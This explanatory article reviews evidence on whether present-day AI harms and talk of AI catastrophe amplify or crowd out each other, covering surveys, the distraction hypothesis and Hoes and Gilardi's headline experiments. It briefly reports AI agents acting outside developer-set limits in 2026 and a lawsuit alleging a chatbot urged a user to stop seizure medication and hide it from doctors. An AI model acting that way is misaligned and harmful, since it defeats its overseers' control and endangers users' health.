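# Whether visible present-day AI harms amplify or crowd out concern about AI catastrophe

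## What is being asked and how concern is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people, and some researchers warn that later systems could kill on a vast scale or permanently escape human control. The dispute over how worry about present harms and worry about catastrophe affect each other grew louder after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Some critics hold that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now. News of those harms might also make people more or less worried about a catastrophe.

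In October 2026, for example, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, sued OpenAI over her death in February. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to stop taking her epilepsy medication and to hide the change from her doctors. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of the chatbot, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

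Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely could react in different ways to news that a company's chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. She may now think catastrophe more likely, reasoning that a company that couldn't control a chatbot won't control a far more capable system. She may worry about catastrophe less, because bad medical advice now seems to her the real problem with AI. Or the story may anger her without changing her view of catastrophe.

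### Present-day harms and catastrophic risk

Present-day harms are the injuries and wrongs that AI systems already cause or assist, such as chatbot-linked deaths, sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people), fraud, bias and job loss. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. "Existential risk" refers to the most extreme of these outcomes.

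Researchers define AI catastrophe differently, and their estimates vary with the definition. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms. Assuming no new precautions, the panel gave a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities a probability of 21.5%, and one from false or misleading information 12.8%. Misinformation is also a common example of a present-day harm, so the same topic can count as both a present-day harm and a catastrophic risk. Earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which set its threshold at 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The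 forecasters were different people, but the difference in definitions surely explains some of the gap.

It is also unclear how far ordinary respondents separate the two categories. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran a factor analysis, a technique that groups questions whose answers move together, and found that existential and immediate risks fell into separate groups. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, instead combined an item on extinction with three items on whether AI may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations into one average. Answers to the four items were highly consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, where 1 is perfect consistency). Both results can be right, since Bullock and colleagues' harm items named no particular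 present-day harm and two separate groups of answers can still correlate. But an averaged index cannot show whether one concern amplifies or crowds out the other, because the average could stay flat if one rose while the other fell.

### Two directions of influence

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of AI catastrophe reduces concern about present-day harms, or action on them. Hoes and Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested it by showing people headlines about catastrophe and then asking about immediate harms. Their experiment doesn't measure how a report of a chatbot-linked death affects a reader's view of extinction. To test that, researchers have to show people such reports and then ask about extinction.

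Concern about present-day AI harms can raise or lower concern about AI catastrophe, and vice versa. Crowding out is when a rise in concern about one risk lowers concern about, or attention to, another. Amplification is when a rise in concern about one risk raises concern about another, and a present-day harm that does this for catastrophic risk acts as a bridge to it. Crowding out has its basis in the psychological hypothesis of a finite pool of worry. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the hypothesis that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so a new worry displaces an old one. Amplification has its basis in affect generalisation theory, which predicts that worry spreads from one threat to related threats.

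There is some reason to expect that present-day AI harms affect concern about catastrophe differently from how catastrophe talk affects concern about present-day harms. Marasco (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, modelled how public worries changed in 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019. About 60.6% of the time, rising concern about the economy reduced concern about the environment, while rising concern about the environment increased concern about the economy 61.7% of the time. The data are weak evidence about how individuals think, because the question let each person name only two "most important issues" and the model turned the answers into shares of a fixed total. Still, they make it hard to assume that the effects are the same in both directions. Even if catastrophe talk left concern about deepfakes unchanged, deepfakes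 could still reduce or increase concern about catastrophe.

### Four things called concern

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) contains a typical survey question: "How concerned or worried are you about the possible following outcomes", answered on a scale from 1 to 7. One person may answer 6 because she thinks the outcome is nearly certain, another because he thinks it is unlikely but horrifying. "Concern" can refer to how likely people think an outcome is, how severe they think it would be, how they prioritize it among other issues, or whether they are willing to do something about it.

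People judge the likelihood and severity of catastrophic risks very differently. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 scenarios. Both groups judged existential risks such as civilisational collapse much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging. Either kind of risk could therefore be said to concern them more. Hoes and Gilardi's first study asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. They later judged that this item mixed up likelihood and impact, and asked about the two separately from then on.

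Priority, usually called salience, is how high an issue ranks among the things people think about or want acted on, regardless of how worried they say they are about it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 72.4% of US adults in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey agreed that the safety of AI is one of the most important issues in the world today. Respondents could say the same of many other issues, however, so their agreement doesn't show where AI safety ranks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that when people polled in five countries had to place AI among other problems, they put it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet around 60% of people in several polls say that losing control of AI concerns them.

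Willingness to act is harder to measure, so researchers mostly measure stated intentions instead. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for a petition for responsible AI development and, separately, signing one.

Different measures of concern can shift by different amounts, as a small survey at Harvard shows. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled an audience before and after a talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI threatens extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The proportion who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, even though 54 of the 89 did not change their probability estimate. The survey had no comparison group and its respondents had chosen to attend a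 talk on the subject, so we can infer little about the public from the sizes of the shifts.

The measures are still related. The abstract of *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* reports that, in a survey of 122 risk experts and 150 other people, worry largely explained who wanted more action on risks, and judged probability had a large effect on worry. A news story that changed a reader's probability estimate might therefore change how much she worries and what she wants done. But any of these steps can fail, so a study that measures only probability estimates doesn't show a change in what readers want done.

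### Individuals and institutions

Nothing obvious stops one person from worrying about both deepfakes and extinction, but institutions have limited space, time and money. A newspaper has one front page, a legislature has a limited number of sitting days, and a foundation has an annual budget. Saeri and colleagues give limited resources as the reason organisations have to rank AI risks. Some crowding out within institutions is therefore unavoidable in the short term, although over several years a legislature can set up a second committee and a foundation can raise more money.

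So findings about minds do not carry over to institutions, or vice versa. Individual attention may be limited, like space on a front page, in a way that worry is not. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. As the pandemic took hold, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them did not. A count of social-media posts alone would therefore have shown crowding out, while a survey of how worried people were would have shown none.

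Trippenbach and colleagues, citing earlier political science, argue that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions decide policy more than the public does. If so, a rise in public worry about catastrophe might not change a legislature's agenda until voters also ranked the issue higher relative to others.

### Ratings and forced choice

On a rating scale, respondents rate each risk separately, so ratings of concern about present-day harms and about catastrophe can both rise. The drawback is that people can rate everything near the top. Forced-choice questions, such as rankings and "pick your top three", prevent this by making respondents choose some items over others.

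Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, is a more elaborate version. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, used it to test 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times over. The existential-risk messages scored lowest. This is good evidence that respondents found the other messages more compelling, but it doesn't show how worried people are in absolute terms. If every theme became equally more compelling, the scores would stay the same.

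The two formats can give different results even within one panel. Saeri and colleagues found that the risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 by rated severity but eighth when experts named their top three concerns. This difference may not be due to format alone, because experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but chose their top three from the whole list.

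The answer can depend on how concern is measured. Suppose a group rates its concern about present-day AI harms and about AI catastrophe, each out of 10, then reads a report of a chatbot-linked death and rates both again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about present-day harms | 7 | 8 |
| Concern about catastrophe | 5 | 5.5 |
| Total | 12 | 13.5 |
| Catastrophe's share of the total | 41.7% | 40.7% |

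Both ratings rise, so concern about catastrophe is amplified when measured by level. When measured by share, it is crowded out, because its share falls when it grows by 10% and concern about present-day harms grows by about 14%. Catastrophe's rating would have had to reach about 5.7 to keep its share, so for any result between 5 and 5.7, one analyst could report amplification and another could report crowding out from the same answers. If the researchers had asked only which of the two worries people more, someone with these ratings would have named present-day harms both times, and the researchers would have recorded no change.

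Both calculations are valid. The level of concern is the natural measure of what a reader believes about catastrophe, while share fits better when the total is fixed, as with column inches or grant money.

### What each hypothesis predicts

A third explanation for why the two concerns might go together is a common cause, where some other factor, such as distrust of AI companies, raises both without either affecting the other.

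Researchers could randomly assign half of a sample to read about a chatbot-linked death and the other half to read an unrelated story, then ask everyone to rate their concern about present-day harms and about catastrophe. Because assignment is random, the two groups should start out alike, including in their distrust of AI companies. If concern about present-day harms crowds out concern about catastrophe, people who read about the death will rate present-day harms higher and catastrophe lower than the comparison group does. If it amplifies concern about catastrophe, they will rate both higher. If the two concerns merely share a common cause, they will rate present-day harms higher and catastrophe the same, provided that the story doesn't affect the common cause.

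A story about a negligent company may well increase distrust of AI companies, and that distrust may then raise concern about catastrophe. This would look identical to amplification in the ratings of concern about present-day harms and catastrophe. To tell them apart, researchers could also measure trust after the reading, or add a group that reads about misconduct by an AI company in which no AI system hurts anyone. An unchanged catastrophe rating is also ambiguous, because a dull story would leave both ratings unchanged. It is evidence against crowding out and amplification only if concern about present-day harms rose and the sample was large enough to detect a modest change in concern about catastrophe.

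Most surveys don't use random assignment, so they yield only correlations. Among the voters Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed, those who thought an AI-caused financial meltdown was more likely also tended to think catastrophic risks were more likely, with correlations above 0.5. Either concern could be amplifying the other, or both could have a common cause. Distrust is a plausible one. In Bullock and colleagues' 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults, people who trusted AI companies more perceived less risk from AI, with a correlation of about −0.39.

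Concern about present-day harms and concern about catastrophe can be positively correlated across people even when present-day harms crowd out concern about catastrophe. For example, one person might rate their concern about present-day harms at 8 and about catastrophe at 7, while another rates them at 3 and 2. After both read about a chatbot-linked death, the first person's ratings change to 9 and 6, and the second's to 4 and 1. The story has lowered both people's concern about catastrophe, but a poll taken afterwards would still find that the person more worried about present-day harms is also more worried about catastrophe.

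## The case that talk of catastrophe distracts from present-day harms

The distraction hypothesis is older than ChatGPT. In 2016 the researchers Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo helped organise four workshops that preceded a White House report on the future of AI. The week the report came out, they argued in the *Nature* article *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about the future "are distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems".

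Hospitals, courts and banks already used AI, Crawford and Calo wrote, yet nobody had agreed on how to assess its lasting effects on people. One example was a system that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It recommended sending people with asthma home, although they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as needing further care. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to look for problems like this one and funders to pay for the work, while public debate was mostly about machines that might one day rule or destroy humanity.

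The argument became much more common in 2023. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June, the editors of *Nature* replied to such warnings with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and likened it to a magician's sleight of hand, as Price (2024) recounts in his reply, *Big bang, low bar*.

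Alex Hanna, a sociologist of AI data, and Emily Bender, a linguist, made the case most combatively in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2023). They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and housing discrimination as harms AI already causes. They wrote that AI companies publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

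The UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took a milder position in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). It told the government that concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". It still wanted immediate attention to catastrophes, which it defined as more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in damage, and mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. Its "immediate priorities" also included commercial opportunities, so if ministers had followed its advice, some of the time they would have spent on existential risk would have gone to helping AI companies grow rather than to present-day harms.

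Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) give the fullest academic statement of this case in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. They describe a "visibility gap" between the real consequences of AI, which researchers have documented at length, and the speculative risks that governments discussed at the UK's AI Safety Summit and in the G7's Hiroshima process.

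These writers have several different mechanisms in mind, and any of them could operate without the others.

### News space and legislative time

Talk of extinction may take news coverage and ministers' time away from present-day harms. Technology leaders and celebrities are "monopolizing global discourse" about AI, according to *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a University of Washington announcement of a paper by academic ethicists.

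For talk of catastrophe to crowd out present-day AI harms, coverage of those harms would have to fall when coverage of catastrophe rises, or at least grow more slowly than it otherwise would have. Limited news space doesn't show that this happens, because a story about extinction may displace one about football instead. The same applies to hours in a legislature. The argument is about how institutions divide their attention, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues provide only part of the evidence for it. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, which shows how much evidence governments could have used. They didn't measure how much of the summit's agenda went to each subject, so the size of the gap between the evidence and the attention it received rests on their judgement.

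The distraction argument is also made about the public. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (BMJ, 2024) raises the concern that present-day harms look trifling beside catastrophe: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" If this is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate bias or misinformation as less serious than people who haven't. Many scholars believe something similar. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in 2020 and concluded that the dominant stories about AI distract and mislead the public. But they studied scholars' views of those stories, as they acknowledge, and had no data on readers.

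### Money and expertise

A researcher who spends five years on superintelligence cannot use that time to audit the software that judges use. This was Crawford and Calo's main concern, and it is about institutions such as universities, foundations and government funders.

To confirm that talk of catastrophe distracts from present-day harms, one would have to find grants or people that moved from present-day harms to catastrophic risk, or newcomers who chose catastrophic risk but would otherwise have worked on present-day harms. A donor who funds work on catastrophic risk with money that would otherwise have bought malaria nets has taken nothing from research on bias, so growth in work on catastrophic risk isn't evidence that work on present-day harms has lost support.

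The claim may also be out of date. In 2016 Crawford and Calo complained that researchers had neglected deployed systems. In 2024 Domínguez Hernández and colleagues called research on the harms of AI "expansive", with a substantial share on bias and discrimination, and complained that governments were ignoring this research. Research on present-day harms evidently grew while talk of extinction was growing too. It might have grown faster without the competition, but that is harder to show.

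### Companies that prefer rules for future systems

AI companies have a financial reason to steer lawmakers towards superintelligence and away from present-day harms. A law against biased hiring software costs its maker money this year, whereas a promise to be careful with a superintelligent system costs nothing until someone builds one. Hanna and Bender see this in the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call "toothless".

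Other critics say that the companies want regulation if it hurts their rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the US government license those it trusts to train AI models. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* reports that Emad Mostaque, then head of a smaller competitor, Stability AI, called such licences "a kinda moat". The two accusations are hard to reconcile. The editors of *Nature* said that the image of an all-powerful machine "weakens arguments for regulating the industry", while a moat requires regulation strict enough to keep competitors out. A company could seek both weak rules for its current products and expensive licences for future ones, but critics would need to show that one had done so.

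Much of the argument is about whether the warnings are sincere. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the executives who signed the 2023 statement really feared extinction from existing AI systems or their immediate successors, they should have shut down their data centres. But they may have believed that a less careful rival would carry on without them. Even a cynical warning may fail to distract anyone. Lobbying records and draft laws would settle the matter by showing whether companies pressed for rules on future systems while resisting rules on current ones, and whether lawmakers went along with it.

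### Hype

Warning people that a product's successor may end the world also implies that the product itself is impressive. Hospitals and welfare offices that believe the product is impressive may then buy software that can't do the job well. Unlike the other mechanisms, this one would add to present-day harms even if nobody paid less attention to them.

For warnings of catastrophe to work as hype, people who hear them would have to rate current systems as more capable than other people do, and buyers or investors would have to act on that belief. The warnings would also have to create hype beyond what ordinary marketing creates. Bender herself blames the phrase "artificial intelligence", which she says "sells the tech as more than it is", according to GeekWire. If the name alone oversells the product, companies can produce hype without mentioning extinction.

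### The hypothesis as a formal argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated the hypothesis as premises and a conclusion in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They are not outsiders to the debate, since one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. Their version is roughly this.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI
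   - increases hype and investment,
   - leads technology executives to dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation,
   - leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and
   - leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with those harms.

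The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the pattern exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether the pattern would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted the money and frightened people.

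Executives are prominent too, but academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy executives greatly influenced policy while playing down the risks of their products, so wealth and power explain AI executives' influence better than talk of extinction does. This explains well why politicians listen to AI executives, but not why those executives, unlike tobacco executives, emphasize the danger. Critics answer that warning about a future system creates no liability for the products a company sells now.

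On the third effect, they point out that companies often respond to present-day harms because their brands suffer. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from Google's Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the image feature offline. They also doubt that frightening people would be a good way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters and lawmakers would probably want more of it.

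For the fourth, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, although he is only one governor.

They also reject the second premise as stated, because attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another. But they concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present-day harms might fund the removal of biased and toxic text from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does nothing to prevent it.

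They conclude that the claims behind the hypothesis are "largely unsupported". That seems right about the evidence its best-known advocates had offered, but it does not refute the hypothesis, for two reasons. First, their opening premise requires four effects, so it is false if any one of them is missing. A critic of the AI industry needs only one effect that is real and distracting, and would do better with four separate arguments. Second, the hypothesis is about what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. California's deepfake laws show that legislators could still act on present-day harms, but not how many more laws they would have passed otherwise.

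### How improbable a catastrophe must be before it can be ignored

People who call talk of catastrophe a distraction are claiming both that it takes attention from present-day harms and that it shouldn't. A fire at a school would take a teacher's attention from marking essays, but nobody would call the fire a distraction. Even if talk of catastrophe does take attention from present-day harms, whether it should depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is.

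The philosopher Huw Price focuses on that judgement. His principle, "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could cause rubber seals in the boosters to fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the real risk at around 1 in 100.

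The possible loss from AI is eight billion people, so Price suggests a stricter standard, that of commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the risk is about one in ten million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity.

Price's limit of one in ten million is generous. Suppose we tolerate a risk only if the expected number of deaths, the probability *p* multiplied by the number of people killed *L*, stays below some amount *c*. We may then ignore the risk only if *p* < *c*/*L*. NASA's target implies a *c* of 7 ÷ 100,000, or 0.00007 deaths per launch. If *L* is eight billion, *p* would have to be below about one in 114 trillion. Price's limit allows 800 expected deaths.

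Under the strict version of the rule, anyone can demand our attention by inventing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price agrees that this is a reasonable general worry but says it doesn't arise here, because the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. The lowest figure from the earlier forecasting tournaments, 0.01% for 2030, is a thousand times his limit, although it covers disasters short of extinction. He doesn't make clear what corresponds to a single flight. It could be one new model, one year or the whole development of AI, and the same limit would be much stricter for the whole development than for one model.

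Price objects that the editors of *Nature* dismissed the danger without the expertise or the near-certainty that dismissal would require. He doesn't claim to know that the danger is real. This is a strong reply to anyone who says that extinction is too speculative to discuss at all. It applies less to the Lords committee, which asked for immediate work on catastrophes that it thought unlikely within three years, but the committee's remark that existential concerns are "exaggerated" would need the same kind of support.

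The principle doesn't settle how to divide a budget, however. Even if a risk is too large to ignore, spending the next million dollars on it can be unwise if nobody knows how to reduce it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues similarly that the further ahead we forecast, the faster the unknowns multiply, until planning becomes impractical. Present-day harms, by contrast, have known victims and often known remedies.

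Price accepts that time and money are finite, but he recommends that the same people work on both kinds of risk, because decisions about AI made now may limit later choices. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction. The two kinds of work don't compete for resources when one measure serves both, such as making companies test their models before release, but they do when a measure may help with only one, such as cleaning training data.

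### The reply that the claim was about power

Hoes and Gilardi tested the hypothesis on members of the public. A defender can reply that the public was the wrong group to test, because Crawford and Calo were writing about researchers and funders, the Lords committee about ministers, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues about international summits. A government can drop a bill on algorithmic bias even if voters remain as worried about bias as before.

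Part of the claim is about who gets to speak. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues object that the communities AI harms most have little say in how governments regulate it. A summit could devote half its sessions to bias and still invite only executives. Researchers would not detect that by surveying the public or counting the topics on the agenda. They would have to look at who attended, who drafted the final text and whose proposals ended up in it.

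This reply is a good one, but to use it, some defenders would have to give up their claims about the public. The BMJ article and the scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed made such claims, and Hanna and Bender warned "the broader public" as well as regulators not to fall for the companies' manoeuvre. An experiment on ordinary readers does bear on those claims. Defenders who limit their argument to institutions still need evidence that present-day harms, or the people who suffer them, lost a place on the agenda. They have mostly shown that catastrophe was on it.

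### Restatements since 2025

Hanna and Bender repeated their case in a 2025 book, *The AI Con*. According to a review in Scroll.in, they say that the hype around AI is meant to distract people from its concrete effects, and that those who promise paradise and predict doom are two sides of the same coin. They rejected both predictions again in *Hyping AI*, a KPFA radio programme about the book. As of 2025, two of the hypothesis's best-known advocates had not softened it, and if anything had widened it to count optimistic promises as a distraction too.

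In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a December 2025 paper, argues that sixty years later neither such self-improvement nor strategic misalignment (AI systems scheming against human goals) had appeared, while job losses and the concentration of power were plain to see. The paper therefore calls for a "Bayesian update" towards scepticism about near-term catastrophe, meaning that this long absence should lower our estimate of its probability.

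How far their absence should lower the estimate depends on when we would have expected to see them. If self-improvement requires systems that nobody could build before the 2020s, its absence in 1985 should hardly lower the estimate at all. By the same reasoning, documented cases of AI systems evading human control should raise it. Both the paper and *The AI Con* came out before the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, so neither discusses them.

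Researchers still treated the question as open after those incidents. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call the distraction claim contested in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of seeing AI as human. They think the experimental evidence counts against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts individuals, but doesn't settle whether such talk changes agendas, funding and regulation.

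## What experiments on the distraction hypothesis found

Freire and colleagues based their judgement about individuals on three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. As of October 2026, no other team appears to have repeated them. The strength of the evidence on whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public therefore depends largely on what Hoes and Gilardi asked and how small an effect they could have detected.

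### Five headlines and a questionnaire

Hoes and Gilardi recruited all their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender and let nobody take part twice.

Each experiment had four groups. Three of them read five headlines, each with the opening lines of its story. One group's headlines presented AI as an existential threat, another's covered immediate risks such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third's covered the benefits of AI. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the topic would vary between groups but not the sensationalism.

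Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, which Hoes and Gilardi call "capability". Because this question mixes likelihood with impact, participants in May rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they rated capability, likelihood and impact. Each participant in February and May rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while participants in June rated all the statements.

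Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, including the distraction hypothesis in each one. Preregistering means recording predictions before collecting the data, which stops researchers from claiming afterward that they predicted whatever they found.

### Effects on both kinds of risk

The headlines about existential risk led readers to rate AI as more capable of causing such risks, so the experiments could test the distraction hypothesis. The headlines raised the average rating on a five-point scale by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point.

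The table lists the effects that Hoes and Gilardi report for the existential headlines. Each effect is a difference in points on the scale, and the natural baseline is the group that read no headlines. The raw p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Raw p | Adjusted p |
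|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Existential risks, capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Immediate risks, capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
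| Immediate risks, capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The effect on existential risk looks weaker on the ten-point scale than on the five-point scale. The ten-point scale has nine steps and the five-point scale has four, so a rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale corresponds to about 0.56 on the ten-point scale, but the estimate was only 0.31. The ten-point estimate is imprecise, so chance could explain the gap.

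Seven of the ten rows are about immediate risks, and six of those seven effects are positive. If anything, people who had just read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing harms such as bias and misinformation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, argues from the article's chart that headlines about existential risk clearly increased concern about immediate risks. It adds that this is to be expected, since hearing about a new danger of something rarely makes its other dangers less frightening. The coefficients support a weaker claim, because only the February rise remains significant after adjustment, and it came from the question that Hoes and Gilardi came to distrust.

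A rise in both ratings can count as crowding out if one measures concern by share instead of level. In June, the capability rating rose on the five-point scale by 0.25 for existential risks and 0.12 for immediate ones. Existential risks started lower and rose more, so their share of the total increased and that of immediate risks fell.

### The fall in perceived impact

If bias looks trifling beside extinction, as the BMJ article claimed, existential headlines should lower the perceived impact of immediate risks. In May, perceived impact fell by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale. The raw p-value for this drop was below 0.005, but the adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

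Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested 27 hypotheses in May. If all 27 predicted effects were absent and the tests were independent, each test would still have a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result, so the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi's adjustment also gets stricter as the number of tests grows, but it is milder. In June, for example, it turned a raw p-value of 0.27 into 0.56, while multiplying by that month's 24 hypotheses would have pushed it to the maximum of 1.

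Such a correction makes it harder to claim an effect, which is a useful safeguard when researchers want to report one. But it also makes it easier to conclude that there is no effect, which is this article's main conclusion. An adjusted p-value of 0.051 is not evidence that the headlines had no effect on perceived impact. Readers interested only in the distraction hypothesis, which Hoes and Gilardi singled out in advance, have some reason to look at the unadjusted p-value instead.

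Hoes and Gilardi reran the experiment within a month, which is a better way to deal with a doubtful result than arguing about corrections. The June estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, with a raw p-value of 0.45. This is good evidence that the fall in May was not a general reaction to reading about extinction.

Chance may not fully explain the May result, though. The two estimates are 0.53 points apart, and by a rough calculation from the published figures, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. That slightly overstates the case against chance, because the May fall was singled out for being unusual. Half of the May sample was British, and perhaps British readers reacted differently. The questionnaires also differed. In June everyone, including the control group, rated every statement about existential risk, so people who had read no headlines may also have been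 comparing bias with extinction by the time they judged the impact of bias. That would shrink any difference between the groups. Both explanations are guesses, but anyone could check the British one by analysing the two halves of the May sample separately.

### How large a distraction the June experiment rules out

A p-value of 0.45 doesn't show that the effect is zero. To see which effects remain plausible, one can work backwards from the published numbers to a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that the data don't contradict at the usual standard. In a large sample, a two-sided p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero. So:

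- standard error ≈ 0.11 ÷ 0.755 ≈ 0.146
- 95% interval ≈ 0.11 ± (1.96 × 0.146) ≈ −0.18 to +0.40

This interval is derived from Hoes and Gilardi's figures, but they did not report it. It excludes a fall of 0.42 points, the size of the May effect, but not a fall of 0.1 or a rise of 0.3. A fall of 0.1 would occur if one reader in ten rated the impact of immediate risks a point lower and nobody else changed their rating.

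The same method gives about −0.18 to +0.32 for the perceived likelihood of immediate risks in June, and about −0.11 to +0.39 for capability on the ten-point scale. All of these intervals are consistent with a small distraction effect but not a large one.

Neither side has said how large an effect would have to be to matter. Researchers who want to show that an effect is negligible usually name the smallest effect they would care about before collecting data, then check whether the interval around their estimate excludes it. The June result would count against the critics if they cared only about falls of more than 0.2 points, but it would be inconclusive if they cared about a fall of 0.1. A tiny fall after five headlines could add up over years of reading the news, or it could fade within hours.

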